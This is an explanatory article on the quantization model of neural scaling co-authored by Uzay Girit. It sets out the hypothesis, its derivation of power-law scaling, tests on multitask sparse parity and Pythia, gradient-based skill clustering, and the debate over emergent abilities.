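# Uzay Girit and the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling

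## Who Uzay Girit is and what the quantization model says

Uzay Girit is a machine-learning researcher from Paris and a co-founder of Fulcrum Research, which builds tools for overseeing AI agents. He is also the third of four authors on the paper that introduced the quantization model, a theory of why neural networks improve predictably as they grow.

According to his CV, Girit had already founded Archivy, an open-source program for organising personal knowledge, when he began studying mathematics and computer science at MIT in 2022. He spent 2022 and 2023 in the physicist Max Tegmark's lab, working on the theory of deep learning and on interpretability (finding out what happens inside trained networks), and the scaling paper came out of that period. From March 2024 he worked in MIT's Isola lab on in-context learning, in which a language model learns a pattern from its input without changing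 its parameters. His website, uzpg, also lists the Solar-Lezama lab and Jacob Andreas's lab, where he worked on training language models to collaborate with people. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator lists Fulcrum in its summer 2025 batch, with Girit and Kaivalya Hariharan as founders. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as zef, Girit describes himself as formerly at MIT and now working on agent infrastructure and interfaces.

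Eric Michaud, a doctoral student in Tegmark's group, led the paper, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). In a talk of the same title that December, Michaud (2023) named his three co-authors, Ziming Liu, Girit and Tegmark, and described the model as "ours", one of many that somebody could come up with.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one). Its loss on that token is high if it gave the correct token a low probability, and close to zero if it gave it a probability close to 1.

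To a good approximation, average loss falls with scale as a power law, L ∝ N^−α, where N is the number of parameters and α (alpha) is the scaling exponent. Every doubling of N removes the same fraction of the loss, so a plot with logarithmic axes shows a straight line. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, cite an exponent of about 0.076 for language models and about 0.5 for image classifiers, and note that the line sometimes stays straight over many orders of magnitude. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and for training time. Together they are called neural scaling laws.

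Particular abilities do not always improve this smoothly. A small model may fail at a task, a somewhat larger one may fail as badly, and then at some size performance jumps. Researchers call these emergent abilities, though some dispute whether the jumps are real or come from how people score the tasks. If the jumps are real, a theory of scaling has to explain how the same network can improve smoothly on average but abruptly on particular tasks.

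One clue came from the study of circuits, parts of a trained network that together carry out an algorithm a person can follow. A well-known example is the induction head. If a text contains the sequence A B C and later repeats A B, an induction head raises the probability of C, whatever A, B and C are. It copies the pattern from the context, so the pattern need not have appeared in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these circuits form during a short "phase change" early in training, and that language models acquire most of their in-context learning in the same window. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. They consider the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning circumstantial, and stronger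 for small models than for large ones.

In these transitions, a circuit starts to work abruptly even though the network's parameters change continuously. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied one such transition in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a simplified task and a modified two-layer transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models). They proved that training keeps the parameters within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible settings, and observed that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head.

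In 2022 Neel Nanda connected transitions like this with the smooth loss curves of large models. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum studied grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Nanda suggested that phase changes might be common, and that a smooth loss curve might be the sum of many small ones. Michaud and colleagues name this conjecture as an especially strong influence. But a sum of many small steps could take almost any smooth shape, and the quantization model is an attempt to explain why the shape should be a power law.

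### The hypothesis

The basic unit of the theory is the quantum (plural quanta), an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill that a network has either learned or not. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. In machine learning, "quantization" also has an unrelated meaning, which is storing a network's numbers at low precision.

Michaud and colleagues split their conjecture, the quantization hypothesis, into three parts:

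- QH1: Many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta, and which of these a network has learned determines how well it performs.
- QH2: Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and the effect of scale is to get further down the list.
- QH3: The frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law.

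Some quanta would be very simple. In an interview with Michaël Trazzi, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud mentions putting a comma after "however" and a "t" after "don'". These come up constantly in internet text, and even small models get them right. Other quanta would be facts that are rarely needed, such as where Max Tegmark works, which might help with one prediction in a million or one in a billion. A network with room for only so many quanta would do best to learn grammar first. Some quanta would be algorithms. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", a network needs some way of adding, since memorising every sum becomes impractical as the numbers get larger.

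Michaud concedes in the interview that nothing in a network is fundamentally discrete, since one could always measure how far the parameters are from implementing a given circuit and watch that distance shrink. He calls circuits discrete because of how they affect the loss. For nearly all of training, a circuit either contributes or does not, and the transition is short. Michaud and colleagues call QH1's assumption that *everything* a network learns is discrete in this sense probably their riskiest. QH2 also simplifies by treating the quanta as independent of one another. Some skills presumably build on others, and the paper allows that a hierarchy of dependencies might describe them better.

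### From use frequencies to a power law

Given the three parts, the mathematics is short. Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least often useful. The use frequency of quantum k, written p_k, is the share of prediction problems on which it helps. QH3 says that

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1), for some α > 0,

where ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, is just the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1.

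Two simplifications follow. Every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum (a polygenic prediction would depend on several). And every quantum makes the same difference where it applies: the loss on its problems is b before the network learns it and a lower value, a, afterwards. By QH2, a network that has learned n quanta has learned exactly the first n. Its average loss L_n is then a on the problems that those quanta cover and b on all the others, which comes to

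L_n = a + (b − a) × (the sum of p_k over all k greater than n).

So the whole question is how much of the list remains. For large n an integral approximates the sum well, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α / α. Therefore

L_n − a ≈ [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] × n^−α.

The left-hand side is the excess loss, which more learning could still remove. It falls as a power of the number of quanta learned, with an exponent one smaller than that of the use frequencies. Each new quantum lowers the loss slightly, and because these reductions shrink according to a power law, the remaining excess loss does too.

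How much the rarer quanta matter depends heavily on α. If α were 1, the first ten quanta would cover about 94% of all prediction problems and the first hundred more than 99%. With α = 0.083, roughly the value for language models, the first million cover only about 70%. On this theory, slow improvement over a huge range of scales means that rare skills together matter a great deal.

The power-law result does not depend heavily on the assumption of equal differences. Michaud and colleagues repeat the derivation with other choices for the losses before and after learning, and find that a range of them also give power laws, either exactly or with a small logarithmic correction.

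### Parameters, data and training steps

Developers choose the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training, but they can't directly set the number of quanta, n. The theory needs a separate further assumption to relate each of these three quantities to n.

For parameter scaling, the assumption is that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so n grows in proportion to N and the excess loss falls as N^−α. The result doesn't require strict equality, because random variation in C would average out over many quanta. But if rarer skills systematically took up more parameters, with the capacity of the kth quantum growing as k^γ, the first n quanta would fill about n^(1+γ) parameters and the exponent would drop from α to α/(1+γ).

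When data is the limit, a network is assumed to learn a quantum once the training set contains at least τ (tau) examples that involve it. Among D examples, about D × p_k involve quantum k, so the last quantum learned, n, satisfies D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), this gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because quanta further down the list are rarer. A network twice the size has room for twice as many quanta, but learning twice as many takes 2^(α+1) times the data. This derivation applies to training that passes over the same dataset several times, where the information in the dataset limits learning.

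Large language models have often seen most of their data only once, and in that case the speed of learning may limit how many quanta they learn. The assumption for this case is that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used. If the first quantum takes T steps, the nth takes T × n^(α+1), so after S steps the network has learned about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The excess loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent as for data.

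This last assumption is the least well supported. Michaud and colleagues argue only that if the strength of the training signal for each quantum follows a power law, the learning times may follow one too. The learning time of a real circuit depends on more than frequency. In the simplified setting that Muşat and colleagues studied, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. As with capacity, differences in difficulty unrelated to frequency would mostly change the constant in front of the power law, while a systematic link between rarity and difficulty would change the exponent.

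Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. At that exponent, doubling the parameters cuts the excess loss by about 5.6% (2^−0.083 ≈ 0.944), and using ten times the parameters cuts it by about 17%. Halving it takes about 4,200 times the parameters (2^(1/0.083)), and according to the theory, the larger network has learned about 4,200 times as many quanta. For data, the predicted exponent is 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077. Doubling the data then cuts the excess loss by about 5.2%, and halving it takes about 8,500 times the data, which before rounding is exactly twice the factor for parameters.

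The formulas treat network size and data as separate bottlenecks, so a network learns only as many quanta as the more limiting of the two allows. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same number of examples, so developers can trade size against data to some extent. The paper lists this among the things its model leaves out.

### Two earlier explanations

Power laws are easy to derive, and other theories had done so before the quantization model. In the best-known rival, by Sharma and Kaplan, a network approximates a single function at ever finer resolution. The network maps its data onto a surface, or manifold, with d dimensions. It uses its parameters to divide the manifold into small regions and fits a simple linear function in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters. If the true function is smooth, the error within a region shrinks with the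 square of the region's width. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the width and falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. A small exponent would therefore suggest high-dimensional data under this theory, but many rare skills under the quantization model.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on networks that learned to imitate other, randomly generated networks, which let them control the dimension, and it fitted well. It fitted language models less well. Their measured exponent implied a dimension of about 53, but the dimension Sharma and Kaplan measured inside GPT-type models was at least 90, which would give an exponent of at most 0.044. This is still consistent with the theory, which only requires the exponent to be 4/d or more, because a function with some special structure can be easier to learn than a generic one.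 Their example is a problem that splits into independent parts, each of which the network handles along its own path, and this already goes some way towards the idea of a network made of separate skills.

If Sharma and Kaplan are right, a larger network approximates the same function as a smaller one, but more accurately everywhere. Under the quantization hypothesis, the larger network has everything the smaller one had plus the next items on the list, and someone could in principle understand it by going through the list. In his interview with Trazzi, Michaud says he is unsure which account fits language, and he presents his own partly as a counterpoint to the view that everything is smooth.

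The closest predecessor is a model of data scaling by Marcus Hutter of DeepMind. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), he looked for the simplest system that could reproduce the observed exponents, since any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters gives a data exponent of 1/2 or 1, and the measured ones are smaller. His data consist of infinitely many distinct features, such as words, each with a fixed label. The learner only memorises, so it labels a feature correctly only if it has seen that feature before. After n examples, the chance of an error is therefore the chance that the next feature is new. This equals the sum over all features of θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n, where θ_i is the frequency of feature i. Features with a frequency near 1/n dominate the sum, because more common ones have almost certainly appeared already and much rarer ones hardly ever appear. If the frequencies fall as i^(−(α+1)),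 the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)).

That is the data exponent of the quantization model, which Hutter derived two years earlier by nearly the same argument. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and point out what they changed. Hutter's learner needs to see each feature only once, which makes any one learning curve very noisy. Requiring many examples of each feature smooths the curve. Hutter also did not consider network size, while the newer model covers both parameters and training steps. Michaud and colleagues also try to find the quanta in a real language model.

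Hutter's analysis also shows how much the scaling laws depend on QH3. When he let the feature frequencies fall exponentially, far faster than any power law, the error still fell as a power of the amount of data, but with an exponent of 1. A power law in data is therefore weak evidence for power-law frequencies, and the small measured exponents are better evidence. For parameters, however, the power law does depend on QH3, because if each quantum takes the same number of parameters and the use frequencies fall exponentially, the excess loss also falls exponentially.

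It is less certain that power-law frequencies set the exponent for language. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) examines artificial data in which high-level features generate tuples of lower-level ones by fixed rules, some much more common than others. For classification, the error falls with Hutter's exponent after a long initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy. For next-token prediction, the task on which language models train, the loss falls as a power law even when all the rules are equally common, and uneven frequencies do not change the long-run exponent.

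## Testing the model on artificial data and on Pythia

The derivation shows that power-law use frequencies could produce the observed scaling laws, but it doesn't show that any real network learns this way. Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a dataset they built to satisfy the hypothesis, so they knew every skill and its frequency in advance. They then looked for the same pattern in Pythia, where nobody knows what the skills are.

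### Multitask sparse parity

The artificial dataset, multitask sparse parity, consists of many small puzzles about strings of 0s and 1s. The answer to each puzzle is the parity of a few particular bits, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if they contain an even number. Each input has control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position specifies the puzzle. The task bits determine the answer.

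Suppose there are three puzzles and five task bits. Puzzle 1 uses task bits 1 and 4, puzzle 2 uses bits 2 and 5, and puzzle 3 uses bits 3 and 4. In the input 010 10011, the control bits (010) select puzzle 2. Task bit 2 is 0 and bit 5 is 1, so there is only one 1 and the answer is 1. If the control bits were 100 and the task bits stayed the same, puzzle 1 would apply. Bits 1 and 4 are both 1, so the answer would be 0.

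The network has to learn from examples which bits matter for which puzzle. If the answer depends on three random bits, someone who knows only two can do no better than guess, so each puzzle is a good stand-in for a quantum.

The main experiment used 500 puzzles, or subtasks, and 100 task bits, three of which mattered for each subtask. Michaud and colleagues set α to 0.4, so the frequency of the ith subtask was proportional to i^−1.4. The most common subtask accounted for about 35% of the examples and the rarest for about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Some runs used fresh examples for 200,000 steps, and others reused a fixed training set of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

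The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped quickly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, and the mean loss fell smoothly as a power law. Network size and the amount of data had a similar effect, each with a rough threshold above which a network learned a given subtask. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns.

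The exponents fitted less well. For training steps, the theory predicts α/(α+1), about 0.29 here, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to learning times. In the theory, a subtask ten times as rare takes ten times as many steps to learn, but in the experiment it took only about 6.5 times as many (the time scaled as the frequency to the power −0.81). Using the measured power in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, which accounts for less than half of the gap.

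The length of the list may explain some of the rest. The theory assumes infinitely many quanta, but the list has only 500 subtasks, so the remaining loss shrinks faster than a power law as the network nears the end of the list. Going from 10 learned subtasks to 100 would remove about 60% of the excess loss on an infinite list, but about 75% on a list of 500.

The results also differed from the theory's predictions when Michaud and colleagues varied α. The parameter exponent was lower than predicted for small α and higher for large α. For small α, the loss also fell considerably faster with data than predicted. They suspect this happened because they recorded each network at its lowest average test loss, often before it had learned every subtask it eventually would. When they counted the later subtasks too, the number learned grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted. This is fairly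 good evidence that learning a skill requires a certain number of examples, even though the loss did not follow the predicted curve.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the exponents also depend on the settings of Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. At the settings that performed best, the step exponent tended to lie between the quantization model's α/(α+1) and the higher value α, predicted by the paper's rival "Domino" model. So the experiment supports the mechanism (many abrupt improvements that average into a power law) much better than it supports the exact formulas.

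The artificial dataset is also a favourable test for the model because it was built from separate skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) lists the independence of the subtasks as a main limitation of both the dataset and the theory, and introduces a version of the dataset in which some puzzles combine others.

### Token losses in Pythia

EleutherAI, a research group, trained the Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Michaud and colleagues ran seven of them on about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set and recorded the loss on every token. These seven models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back).

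"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports an exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller Pythia models. It excludes the largest because that model did not fit the line. The exponent is close to the 0.076 from earlier work, but six points are not many, and the excluded model is at the end of the range that matters most for predicting the effects of further scaling.

They also measured how the loss fell during training and got exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, below the predicted 0.077. Each model's fixed size could explain some of the shortfall, because it limits how far longer training can reduce the loss. On sparse parity, by contrast, the networks had improved faster than predicted.

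In the simplified theory, every token has one of two losses. The losses fall into two such groups on sparse parity, but not in Pythia. Losses near zero are by far the most common in Pythia, and larger models have more of them, which fits the theory reasonably well. But these tokens contribute little to the average loss. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. The scaling law for average loss therefore depends heavily on tokens that the models still predict badly.

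Michaud and colleagues then plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. For some tokens, the loss fell sharply between one size and the next, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They interpreted the tokens with abrupt curves as monogenic, meaning that the prediction benefits from a single quantum, and the others as polygenic, meaning that it benefits from several (the terms come from genetics). The loss on a polygenic token falls in stages if networks of different sizes are the first to learn its quanta, and the curve looks smooth if there are very many of them.

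This interpretation assumes the hypothesis is true, as the paper acknowledges. A theory that allows any number of quanta per token can fit a smooth curve as easily as an abrupt one. Michaud and colleagues concede that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that it could be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most predictions depend on many hidden quanta. Larger networks may also learn something different from smaller ones, rather than the same things and more.

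The abrupt curves are ambiguous too. The study used one training run per model size, and a different random start could have changed the loss on any particular token. Even if a token's expected loss falls steadily with size, the plot will show a sudden drop if one model happens to do a little worse than expected and the next a little better. Among 10 million tokens, some will look like this by chance. The curves also have only seven points, with each model on average about 2.6 times the size of the one before, so a fast but continuous improvement between two sizes would look the same as a jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size from different random starts. If the average loss still dropped sharply, noise would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers would also need more closely spaced sizes to tell a jump from a steep slope.

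### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Finding the quanta of a language model first requires a way to tell which predictions rely on the same skill. Grouping predictions by the predicted token does not work well, because predicting the same token can require different skills in different contexts. For example, a line break may follow a heading or a line that has reached its maximum length. Grouping by the last few words also fails, since the relevant information may be much further back in the text.

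Michaud and colleagues instead use gradients. The gradient of a prediction is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that prediction would change if someone adjusted that parameter slightly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, the numbers for that part should be similar in both lists. If they rely on different parts, the large numbers should appear in different places. The method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), has four steps:

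1. Compute the gradient g_i of the loss for each prediction i.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction, ĝ_i.
3. For every pair of predictions, take the cosine of the angle between their gradients, C_ij = ĝ_i · ĝ_j, and convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1: Ĉ_ij = 1 − arccos(C_ij)/π.
4. Group the predictions by spectral clustering, an algorithm that looks for groups with high similarity inside them and low similarity between them. The user chooses the number of groups.

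In a network with only two parameters, suppose two predictions have gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.284 radians, or 16 degrees. The similarity is 1 − 0.284/π, or about 0.91. If the second gradient were (−4, 3), the two would be at right angles and the similarity would be 0.5, which is roughly typical of unrelated predictions. The similarity reaches 0 only if the gradients point in opposite directions.

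QDG takes a lot of computation, because every gradient has millions of entries and the method compares every pair of predictions. Michaud and colleagues applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, and to 10,000 tokens. They chose tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least about 90%, partly because a model that gets a prediction wrong may have no skill to find, and partly because they expected such tokens to be closer to monogenic. They also removed tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence, because these were very common and QDG had not grouped them well in early experiments. The poor grouping is a concern for the method, since induction heads, which do this kind of copying, are among the best-understood circuits in language models.

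With 400 clusters, many of the groups made sense. One consists of numbers that continue a sequence, and the correct token varies between examples, so the cluster does not just group identical outputs. Another consists of line breaks in text with a fixed line length, where the model has to track line length. Most clusters contain a single predicted token, but their examples usually share a reason for predicting it. QDG gave similar results on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. Its clusters include "time" after "Once upon a", the comma after phrases like "a few moments later", and nouns that the story has already mentioned.

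Not all the clusters were coherent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the theory because researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, and what they find often does not correspond to a skill a person can interpret. The clusters also cannot show that skills are discrete, because the algorithm puts every token into exactly one group whether or not the model's knowledge divides up that way. As the paper admits, this treats every token as monogenic, which is probably unrealistic.

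### Do the cluster sizes follow the predicted power law?

The clusters do allow a test of QH3, the assumption that use frequencies follow a power law. If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, its size should reflect how often the model uses that quantum. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that the frequencies fall as k^−1.083 with rank k, so a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08.

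There is no obviously right number of clusters, so Michaud and colleagues tried many and measured the slope of the outer envelope of the resulting curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, and they conclude that the result is roughly compatible with the theory. In the abstract they "tentatively find" this agreement, and they note that some of the curves do not look like clean power laws.

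The agreement is looser than it looks, because the scaling exponent α equals the steepness of the slope minus 1. A slope of −1.08 means an α of about 0.08, while −1.24 means 0.24. With an α of 0.24, halving the excess loss would take about 18 times the parameters instead of about 4,200 times. An uncertainty of 0.2 is more than twice the α that the test is meant to confirm.

Michaud and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from simulated gradients, which they generated as random clusters with added noise. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, the simulation reproduced the irregular shape of the Pythia curves, and the envelope's slope was off by around 0.2. They also ran QDG on a network that had learned multitask sparse parity, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, and QDG recovered about −1.1.

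That error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 used to judge the Pythia result, though "at least 0.2" does leave room for it. On sparse parity, QDG made the distribution look flatter than it was, while on Pythia the measured slope was already steeper than predicted. If QDG flattened the Pythia slope by the same amount, the true value would be about −1.5, much further from −1.08. The bias may well be different for a language model, so there is no strong reason to apply that correction. But the sparse parity network is the only real network on which anybody could check the answer, and its result is no reason to think that the errors on Pythia cancel out. The choice of tokens could distort the slope further, because the sample left out copying and any skill that rarely makes the smallest model confident. The match is therefore weak support for QH3 in language. It is also a 2023 result from a very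 small model, and a better clustering method could give a different slope.

### Later ways of finding skills

Researchers have since developed other ways to find skills from gradients. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) describes two from 2025. GradientSpace, by Sridharan and colleagues, groups gradients to identify "latent skills" and trains specialised parts of a model on them. Mode-Conditioning, by Wu and colleagues, recovered functional groups of examples from gradients with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a method finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. This result supports QDG's basic assumption that similar gradients indicate similar functions, at least where the groups are clear enough to check.

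*Gradient Atoms* looks for recurring directions in the gradients of training examples, without using labels for particular behaviours. The researchers then changed the model along these directions, and its behaviour shifted substantially and controllably. This is a stronger test than reading clusters to see whether they make sense. A cluster may be coherent only because its texts are similar, but if changing the model along a direction changes a particular behaviour, that direction has something to do with how the model produces it.

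*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tries to find several abrupt changes inside one smooth loss curve, a problem closer to that of polygenic tokens. Its method, POLCA, splits the change in loss during training into contributions from different directions in parameter space, then groups examples whose contributions follow similar curves. The researchers tested it on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed separate skills for the different digits of the answer, but not the skill of carrying a 1, since examples with a carry made up at most 51% of any cluster. POLCA found both the digit skills and carrying. So at least in this small case, an ordinary loss curve did conceal a distinct skill, as the polygenic interpretation requires, though this doesn't show that most smooth curves in language models do.

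*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) takes a different approach. It estimates how each component of a model would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the data, then clusters tokens that produce similar responses. Its theory concerns "modes" of the data, which the paper describes as very similar to quanta. On Pythia-14M, an even smaller model than the one Michaud and colleagues used, the researchers found 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders, a separate technique for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler components.

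The cluster boundaries still depend on the algorithm's settings, though the researchers found the results robust to reasonable changes. They also report evidence that the clusters from Pythia-14M persist in larger models. The quantization hypothesis requires skills to carry over in this way. The researchers had not yet tried the analysis on frontier models.

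## Emergent abilities, forecasting and later tests of the theory

Michaud and colleagues looked for jumps in the Pythia models' loss on individual tokens. The better-known dispute about emergence, which started the year before their paper, concerns whole tasks, such as arithmetic or multiple-choice exams.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of emergent abilities, which are tasks where models do little better than random guessing up to some size and well above it beyond that size. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280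 billion did much better.

One reported case of emergence shows that failure at one scale can be a poor guide to performance at a larger one. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google later scaled PaLM, which lacked the suggested architectural changes, to 540 billion parameters and got above-chance results.

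Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that language models' outputs improve gradually and that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong digits falls evenly over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

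Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. When they rescored the same outputs by roughly how many digits were wrong, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models had a low but above-chance accuracy, which a small test set can't distinguish from zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, though that share could partly reflect how often people use those scores. For a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump and rescored its results with the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

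Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found it already improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they considered the lack of partial credit at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that a multiple-choice score changes only when the right option becomes the most probable one. Neither observation can be used to predict the size at which the score will start to rise. In October 2026, the textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

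### What the quantization model adds

Schaeffer and colleagues show that a smooth loss can produce a sudden jump in the score. They assume that the loss on the task falls smoothly, and cite neural scaling laws as one reason. But scaling laws describe the loss averaged over a wide variety of text. In the quantization model, that average is smooth even though the loss on each monogenic prediction drops all at once, so a smooth average is no evidence that the loss on any particular task is smooth. The direct evidence from GPT-3 is also limited, because only four sizes were available and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. A sudden drop in the loss between sizes could go unnoticed.

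According to the quantization model, performance on a task jumps with scale if the task needs a single quantum, or several that are used with similar frequency, and improves gradually if the frequencies are spread out. Suppose a task needs 20 quanta, all ranked between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 by frequency of use. Since the number of quanta learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a network goes from having none of them to having all of them as it grows by 10%. If the ranks run from 10,000 to 10 million instead, the same progress takes a thousandfold increase in size. BIG-Bench already included measures of "breakthroughness" and "linearity" for each task, and Michaud and colleagues interpret high breakthroughness as the first case and high linearity as the second.

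The scoring method still affects how abrupt an improvement looks. If a problem needs three quanta, with ranks 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, its loss falls in three stages, but its exact-match score may stay at zero until the network learns the last one. Schaeffer and colleagues could then be right that the score exaggerates the jump, even if the underlying skills are discrete, as in the quantization model.

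As with single tokens, this flexibility is also a weakness, because the model doesn't predict which tasks will jump. It also gives no independent reason to think that the smooth curves Schaeffer and colleagues found come from many small steps. A jump would be better evidence for discrete skills if it still appeared with a continuous metric and in repeated training runs.

### Training the same model many times

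In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random starts for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth curve, depending on chance.

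Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of each answer, which changes continuously. The runs still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers when the researchers varied the depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. They take this point to be the minimum capacity for the skill, though most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

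Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much. For a more realistic test, they instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored roughly at chance level or better. At 10%, the MMLU losses also formed two groups, while the training losses had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

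This may explain some of the jump that Wei and colleagues saw across MMLU's 57 subjects. A model that can't use the answer format fails in every subject, whatever it knows, so lacking that one skill can hold back all its scores. Its knowledge could still grow gradually.

The results support the quantization model's idea that a network either has a skill or lacks it, at least for these tasks. They count against the strict order of QH2, since two networks of the same size trained on the same data can learn different skills. They also complicate the test that Michaud and colleagues had proposed for Pythia, which averages results over random starts. In the addition experiment, the average rose gradually even though individual runs mostly either succeeded or failed, so researchers would need to look at the whole distribution of results.

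Random variation of this kind need not change the scaling law. Suppose chance multiplies the size at which a run learns each skill by a random factor m, with the same distribution for every skill. The expected excess loss is then proportional to the average of (N/m)^−α, which still falls as N^−α. The exponent would change only if chance affected rare skills systematically more or less than common ones. Zhao and colleagues used small models and partly reset ones, so it's uncertain how far their results carry over to ordinary pretraining.

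### Forecasting from use frequencies

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object that nobody can test the claim that scale brings new abilities, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. The quantization model could in principle supply those details. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a capability by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text.

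The forecast follows from the formulas for parameters and data. A network learns a quantum once it has enough examples, so the data needed is inversely proportional to p, the frequency with which the quantum is used. The number of parameters needed is proportional to the quantum's rank, which grows as p^(−1/(α+1)). With α = 0.083, a skill used half as often needs twice the data and about 1.9 times the parameters (2^(1/1.083)). Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8.

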